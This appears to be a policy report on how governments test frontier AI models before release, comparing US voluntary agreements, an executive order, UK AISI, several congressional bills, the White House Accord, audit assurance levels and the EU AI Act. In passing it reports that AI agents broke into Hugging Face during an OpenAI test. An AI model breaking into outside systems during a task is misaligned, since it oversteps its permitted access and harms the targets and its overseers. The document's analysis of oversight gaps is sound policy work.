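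The Fable 5 case could make other companies either more or less open with officials. Some may show officials their models earlier, hoping to settle any objections before launch. Others may worry that officials will use what they learn to justify a restriction. Cooperation clearly didn't protect Anthropic from the suspension. But the suspension doesn't show that the company's openness caused its trouble, since the Amazon report came from outside the government's tests.

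CAISI's position makes this harder because it and the office that enforces export controls both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to Lutnick. A company that gives CAISI a model with its safeguards removed is therefore giving it to the department that can make the company apply for an export licence. Clear rules on how the testers may share their findings would help, but the public doesn't know whether the agreements contain any.

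Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law, and that this action fell short. The accord that the companies signed in September didn't provide such a process. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility but complains that the industry still doesn't know when, how or on what grounds the government can step in.

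### How UK AISI differs

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. It has no statutory right to demand a model and no power to delay a release. It relies on agreements with companies, such as the one Microsoft signed around the time of its American agreement, and on the working relationships it has built since 2023.

In return, the institute's staff look for flaws in a company's safeguards before criminals can find them, and the company can tell customers that a capable outsider has examined its model. These benefits last only as long as the institute does good work, so it has a reason to hire well and publish results that other experts respect.

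The institute's main public link to the intelligence agencies is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. In the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised on the design and on what the result meant, while the institute ran the test and published the figures. In Britain, then, civilians do the testing and intelligence officials advise them, whereas the American order makes an intelligence chief the judge and leaves the civilian testers' role uncertain. The British arrangement makes it easier to publish results and to employ people without high-level clearances. But outsiders don't know how much secret intelligence GCHQ shares with the institute, so they can't tell whether its testers know much more about attackers than a good private firm does.

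In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) calls the American centre a "bit player" in current debates about AI and describes its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful. The comparison is fair for their testing work, but it could mislead people about their governments' authority.

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A civilian centre in the Commerce Department | The NSA director decides which models are covered | A civilian institute in the science ministry |
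| Weapons and attacks covered | Cyber, biological and chemical, with nuclear expertise through TRAINS | Cyber only | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical |
| When testing happens | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release |
| What the public sees | Occasional reports, mostly on Chinese models | The order, but not the framework or benchmark | Regular reports with figures |
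| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The last row is the same for all three, but the US government can restrict an American company by other means, as it did with Anthropic. If UK AISI found that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the institute could only warn the public or ask the American government to act.

Britain's access also depends partly on the US government. Lutnick's letter applied to foreign persons anywhere in the world and, as written, would have included the British officials who had just helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. The interruption was short, since UK AISI was running tests on Mythos 5 by late July. But a longer dispute between an American company and its government could leave the institute unable to test the models it was most worried about, even if it had good relations with the developer.

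### What voluntary testing misses

The Congressional Research Service says the American framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

Refusal matters most if the companies that refuse have something to hide. Suppose ten developers each have a model above the cyber threshold, and eight submit theirs. If the other two refused because their own tests had gone badly, officials have missed the models they most needed to examine.

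The government has ways to pressure developers that refuse testing. Campus Technology lists government purchases, research funding, classified contracts and export controls, and suggests that leading developers may have little commercial choice. Ropes & Gray similarly expects that voluntary terms could become terms companies have to accept. This pressure probably works best on large companies that want government business. A small developer with a capable model and no federal contracts has less to lose by refusing, and would also find it harder to pay for the lawyers and secure systems that a classified review requires.

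A lack of time affects some tests much more than others. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that granted the full period would roughly match the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a tester could fit in more than 40 consecutive runs, and many more by running copies of the model in parallel. But Zero Energy already existed, and 30 days would be far too short to build another range like it if a new model did something that no existing test could measure. A laboratory study of novices would also take too long.

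Officials can partly solve this by keeping difficult tests ready and asking for early versions of the model during training. The order allows developers to approach the government about models under development, but developers decide how early to do so.

Models that a company keeps for its own use never enter the process, because the order's timetable counts back from the day a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners. Such models can still do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, not while working for a customer.

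A model may also become more dangerous after its review, without any change to its weights, when people find better prompts or connect it to better tools. A model that falls just below the NSA's threshold in March could be well above it by September. CAISI's agreements allow for testing after release, but the order doesn't mention such testing.

Open-weight models, which the administration reportedly excluded from the August framework, are a larger omission. The practical reason for excluding them is that a 30-day preview is mostly useful if the developer can still limit who gets the model, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But that is also a reason to test such models before their developers publish the weights. If open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, the gap that UK AISI found, an ability that the NSA considers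 serious enough to review in a closed model could be available to anyone within a year, through a model that the NSA's framework never covered.

Foreign developers can also decline to take part, and Chinese companies have little reason to show an unreleased model to the NSA. The two institutes can still test the models those companies release, as they did with Kimi K3. Their early results gave defenders some warning, but the institutes could not make Moonshot delay releasing the weights or strengthen the model's safeguards.

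## Compulsory review, outside auditors and other proposals

No federal law requires American developers to show their models to the government. Some bills in Congress would make government tests compulsory, and others would make companies answer to licensed private auditors. One research group has proposed that federally funded research centres check the government's own work. Congress had passed none of the bills by the start of December 2026, and any it hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

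A December 2024 bill, now defunct, proposed compulsory review of AI models. It would have created an office to evaluate them for national-security risks and banned companies from deploying risky ones, according to the entry for the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, officials who had spent months dismissing such risks began to consider compulsory review like the Food and Drug Administration's, Charlie Bullock writes in a commentary first published by Lawfare.

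### Compulsory government review

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Their bill, as MeriTalk describes it, would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes rules for the models that the law covers, together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before a developer first releases such a model, or releases a substantially modified one, it gives the NSA access. It also hands over information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release.
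3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can extend the review once, by another 30 days.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it releases the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead.

The NSA would have "full access" to the models, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The agency would therefore obtain the models, test them and judge the results. Press accounts of the bill mention no duty to publish the findings.

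Gottheimer's main reason is that companies with something to hide can decline a voluntary test. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he accepts that responsible companies cooperate, as Anthropic did over Mythos, but says the country cannot count on this always being the norm. This is a good argument because voluntary testing misses companies that refuse.

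His choice of agency is harder to defend. The NSA knows a lot about hackers but has no obvious expertise in biology or chemistry, so it would have to borrow specialists from CAISI and the national laboratories. It may also want to keep for its own use some of the flaws a model finds. A compulsory scheme would also put information about every covered model in the government's hands. The Congressional Research Service warns that even under the voluntary order, concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

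Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in a different agency, the Energy Department, in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to take part before putting any system that passes a set threshold of computing power on the market. The department would define the threats, receive the models, test them and judge the results. The bill leaves Congress to decide later what a permanent system of approval should look like.

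The Energy Department is the better choice to test for nuclear-weapons risks, since it already holds the secrets, and its laboratories also have expertise in dangerous chemicals. It knows less than the NSA about who is planning a cyberattack. A threshold based on computing power lets a company tell in advance whether the law applies to it, which a classified threshold does not. However, a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall below the threshold.

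Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants CAISI to lead the development of compulsory requirements and wants companies to pass a review of their models' cyberattack and weapons abilities before they can win government contracts, the Miami Herald reported. The group also wants Congress to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department. A rule about contracts is easier to enforce than a ban on release, but it has little effect on a company that doesn't sell to the government.

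The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, would have kept government testing voluntary. It would have established CAISI in law and had it write voluntary security standards, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI in the financial years 2027 to 2029. That is ten times what CAISI gets now. The compulsory parts were outside audits and reporting duties for the leading developers, with possible fines for breaking the rules, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) explain in *US Federal*.

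The sponsors then split up the draft, because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A related bill, H.R. 9363, would provide for voluntary agreements on classified or unclassified tests (House Science Committee, 2026). The agreements could cover cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but companies located in "foreign adversary" countries could not sign them.

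Keeping the tests voluntary avoids a fight over licensing, and a centre with $100 million a year could do far more of them. But a company could still refuse, so voluntary testing doesn't answer Gottheimer's point. His bill would give the government power over companies that refuse but, as far as press accounts show, would not provide new money for using that power.

### Would review slow American companies down?

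Opponents fear that compulsory review would delay American models and send customers to foreign competitors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September President Trump mocked AI executives for inviting regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush. Gottheimer replies that his bill is meant to let the United States "win the race the right way".

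A review of 30 or 60 days would put companies at some disadvantage. Closed models lead open-weight models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. If the NSA took its full 60 days to review every closed American model, and developers of open-weight models faced no such wait, that lead would shrink to roughly 2 to 5 months. But the delay would not grow from one model to the next, because a company's engineers can work on the next model while the NSA reviews the current one.

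The financial cost of a delay is also smaller than the new model's total sales, because customers keep paying for the old model in the meantime. In a hypothetical case where a new model would earn $1 billion a month and the model it replaces earns $700 million, a one-month delay would cost the company $300 million. The cost would be higher if some customers left for a competitor and didn't come back.

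Compared with the current voluntary system, Gottheimer's bill would add no delay for a developer that already gives the government the full 30 days allowed by Executive Order 14409, unless the NSA used its extension. Under the voluntary system, Anthropic's customers still lost Claude Fable 5 for 18 days after they had started to use it. Most businesses would probably find it easier to plan for a known wait before launch than for an interruption like that.

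The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has put a much larger number on the cost of regulation. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI. It also measures the cost of many different state laws, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of a single federal review lasting a month or two.

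The objection is strongest for open-weight models. If an American company has to wait two months to publish its weights while a Chinese company publishes immediately, users anywhere can download the Chinese model, and the United States becomes less competitive without gaining much safety. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices and bar agencies from buying software that relies on them. That would protect the government's own systems, but private companies could still switch to Chinese models.

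Letting a company release its model when the government misses the deadline addresses the fear of endless delay, but it also means a model could be released before its review is finished. Suppose five developers each submit six new or substantially modified models a year. The NSA would have 30 reviews to do, with two or three under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. CAISI took until May 2026, nearly two years after its first agreements, to complete its first 40 or so evaluations. If the NSA fell behind, the reviews most likely to miss the deadline would be those of models with unfamiliar abilities, because testers might need months to develop tests for those abilities.

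Congress could fix this without allowing unlimited delay. If the NSA ran out of time, the law could let the company release the model to vetted customers while testers finished, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The risk of delay is therefore a good reason to set a short deadline, cover few models and staff the agency well, but a weaker reason to let the few companies with the most capable models decide whether anyone else examines them.

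### Government decisions with outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the voluntary order but add a check on the NSA. Its main criticism is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's control, because the Congressional Research Service notes that CISA and other parts of the government share the work of developing the benchmark. But they all work in secret, and the director still makes the final decision on each model.

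Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint FFRDCs, privately run research centres that work for government sponsors, as assessors. They would work between the developer and the agencies, and the agencies would keep the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after outside assessors examine them. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, because the order contains none.

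The federation chose FFRDCs for practical reasons. MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute all have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they already have secure facilities and working relationships with the agencies involved. Unlike most private testers, they can read classified information and are financially independent of the developers whose models they would assess, since their operating agreements restrict outside work.

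These centres are not independent of the government. The NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the federation names, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that pays for it. The Defense Department could reduce this problem by giving the job to a centre with a different sponsor, or by letting assessors report disagreements to Congress.

The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, staff and facilities. That is plausible for a few models a year, but less so if the whole review has to fit into 30 days, since the assessor and the NSA would both need time with the model.

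In December 2026 this was only a proposal. The administration could probably adopt most of it without new legislation, which makes it easier to try than any of the bills. It would give nobody the power to stop a release. The public would learn how the government chooses trusted partners, but not how a particular model did in its tests.

### Private auditors under public rules

California lawmakers proposed an early version of the private approach in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. These bodies would have set the detailed standards, examined developers and judged the results. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Supporters hoped that specialists would update their standards faster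 than a legislature could. Critics could object that developers would look for the most lenient certifier, and supporters could reply that the state could withdraw a lenient body's status.

Another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules on their conduct and conflicts of interest. It didn't assign anyone to test for weapons risks or give anyone the power to stop a release. Both bills belonged to a legislative session that ended on 30 November 2026, when any bill that hadn't become law lapsed.

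Illinois went further. Its legislature had already passed SB 315, a safety bill for frontier models, when the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Congress might now override SB 315 through the federal FRONTIER Act, which would displace state laws including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The essay adds that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties.

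#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act took over the part of the Great American AI Act draft that dealt with the most capable models. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each of them would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a licence from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The arrangement would work like this:

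1. The IVO submits its methods and its staff's qualifications to the under secretary, who also checks that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The company gives the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO's report has to describe any significant limit on that access.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the company and the government at the same time.
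4. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has 7 more days to say whether the fixes are adequate.
5. The company publishes a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. Officials can have the under secretary review any redaction that they think goes too far.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it tells the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company.

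Sending the report to the company and officials at the same time is a simple and valuable protection, because the company cannot soften the findings before officials see them. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers without undermining American innovation.

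A drawback of the size limits is that a company with a dangerous model but only $3 billion in revenue would not need an IVO. If it had also spent $1 billion on AI development, it would need a yearly outside audit, but that audit checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

The bill also doesn't make a company wait for the IVO before releasing a model. The IVO's reports are due only every six months, so a company could release a model and replace it before the next report. The IVO has to send a supplementary report if it learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, but the new model may already be on sale by then. Making companies wait would avoid this, but it would cause the delay that critics of government review complain about.

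The company would choose and pay its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to go easy on it. To guard against this, the under secretary would set conflict-of-interest rules and have to revoke the licence of any IVO that loses its independence or fails to spot serious problems. But the bill also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe that a model causes. People who were seriously injured, and the families of those killed or seriously injured, could sue only over wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The shield may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it also makes loss of the licence the main penalty for a careless IVO.

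Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems in an emergency, but it would not create a new system of tests. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, yet it might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

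#### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on private auditors without a public licence. TechRadar reports that its signatories voluntarily committed to internal model evaluations, independent external audits and board oversight. Each company therefore keeps control of its model, chooses its auditor and decides what to do about the findings. Supporters like the arrangement's speed and flexibility. Under it, six companies promised to hire auditors within about three months. Critics object that a company can ignore its auditor without breaking any law. Investors and customers might punish a company that did so, but only if they heard about it.

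Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer outside scrutiny the same month. He wants leading companies to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which at Anthropic would include desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators working inside a company can examine a model long before its launch and see how the company behaves between formal tests, but they may also come to share the company's views. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies. Companies would not choose their evaluators, but the government would need many skilled officials.

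#### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At AAL-1, the lowest level and the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. At AAL-4, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

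The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so the auditors hired under the accord will probably have to take much on trust, however capable they are.

Brundage and colleagues would also have findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and make auditors wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that supervises American accounting firms. Neither the accord's reported commitments nor the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules include such a body, though the under secretary would do some of the same work.

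### Could private auditors handle classified threats?

The assurance levels measure how little an auditor has to trust the company. They leave out the auditor's knowledge of attackers, so an auditor at the highest level could prove that a company had hidden nothing and still not know how many groups wanted to use its model for an attack.

This matters for the FRONTIER Act because it asks IVOs to judge whether a company's precautions are acceptable. They are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely each is. The likelihood of an attack depends partly on secret intelligence. The bill's licensing conditions cover conflicts of interest, methods and technical qualifications, but they don't require anyone at an IVO to hold a security clearance or the government to brief those who do.

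The bill provides some ways around the problem. An IVO can subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, which could be a firm with cleared staff. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk. If intelligence officers learned that a group was trying to make a particular toxin, the under secretary could tell an IVO to examine how well a model's safeguards cover that family of chemicals, without saying why.

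That approach could work well for cyberattacks and much of chemistry and biology, because private testers have most of the technical knowledge they need. It would fail for the details of nuclear weapons, because the auditors could not recognise a correct answer. It also depends on officials passing the right hints to the right people, and an unusual request might reveal something to a company. Private auditors could handle many classified threats with the government's help, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the accord requires the government to provide it.

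### The European Union

The European Union already has compulsory powers over the most capable models, although they are not national-security powers. Its AI Act requires companies that provide these models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply and covers the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

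Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable for a young industry, but it could remove most outside testing for nuclear risks, because hardly any qualified people work outside government.

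The developer judges the results first and reports them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts if the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

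These powers don't create a waiting period before release, so they avoid much of the delay that American critics fear. But the Commission might not examine a model until people have begun to misuse it, and a recall does little once a company has published the weights.

The Commission's larger handicap is that each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act does not change this, and the EU treaties let a country withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. The Commission can therefore make an American company hand over a model, but it cannot make French or German intelligence officers say who might misuse that model. It has much more legal power than a private tester but may know little more about attackers. National agencies could volunteer their conclusions, or suggest which tests matter most, without revealing their sources.

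### What may change in 2027

Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote it with her. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build new models. Illinois and other states could then keep their stricter rules, but companies would lose the single national standard that had attracted many of them to the bill.

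Passing a law will still be difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill. To override a veto by President Trump if every member voted, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

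The administration may act first. The Super Intelligence Force is due to make recommendations around the start of February, although TechRadar notes that its work could be extended or transferred elsewhere. The force could recommend compulsory testing, stronger audits or no change.

The table compares the main arrangements, using the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 as introduced.

| Arrangement | Defines the threat | Gets the model | Runs the test | Judges the result | Publishes | Can stop release |
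|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Commerce, with the Defense Department and NSA | NSA | NSA | NSA | No reported duty | Government, until its deadline passes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department | No reported duty | Government, if the developer won't take part |
| Great American AI Act (draft), government testing | CAISI | CAISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI | CAISI advises, developer decides | CAISI, mainly standards | Nobody |
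| Federation of American Scientists (proposal) | NSA and other agencies | FFRDC and agencies, if the developer agrees | FFRDC and agencies | NSA director | NIST, only the criteria for trusted partners | Nobody |
| SB 813 (California bill) | Private certifier, under state rules | Private certifier, if the developer applies | Private certifier | Private certifier | Depends on state rules | Nobody |
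| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress, Commerce and the developer | Licensed IVO | Developer and IVO | IVO | Developer, with redactions | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| White House Accord (voluntary, in force) | Developer | Developer and its auditor | Developer and its auditor | Developer's board | Developer decides | Developer |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | The code and the developer | Outside evaluators, and the Commission on demand | Developer, outside evaluators, sometimes the Commission | Developer, then the Commission | Developer, in summary | Commission, usually after release |
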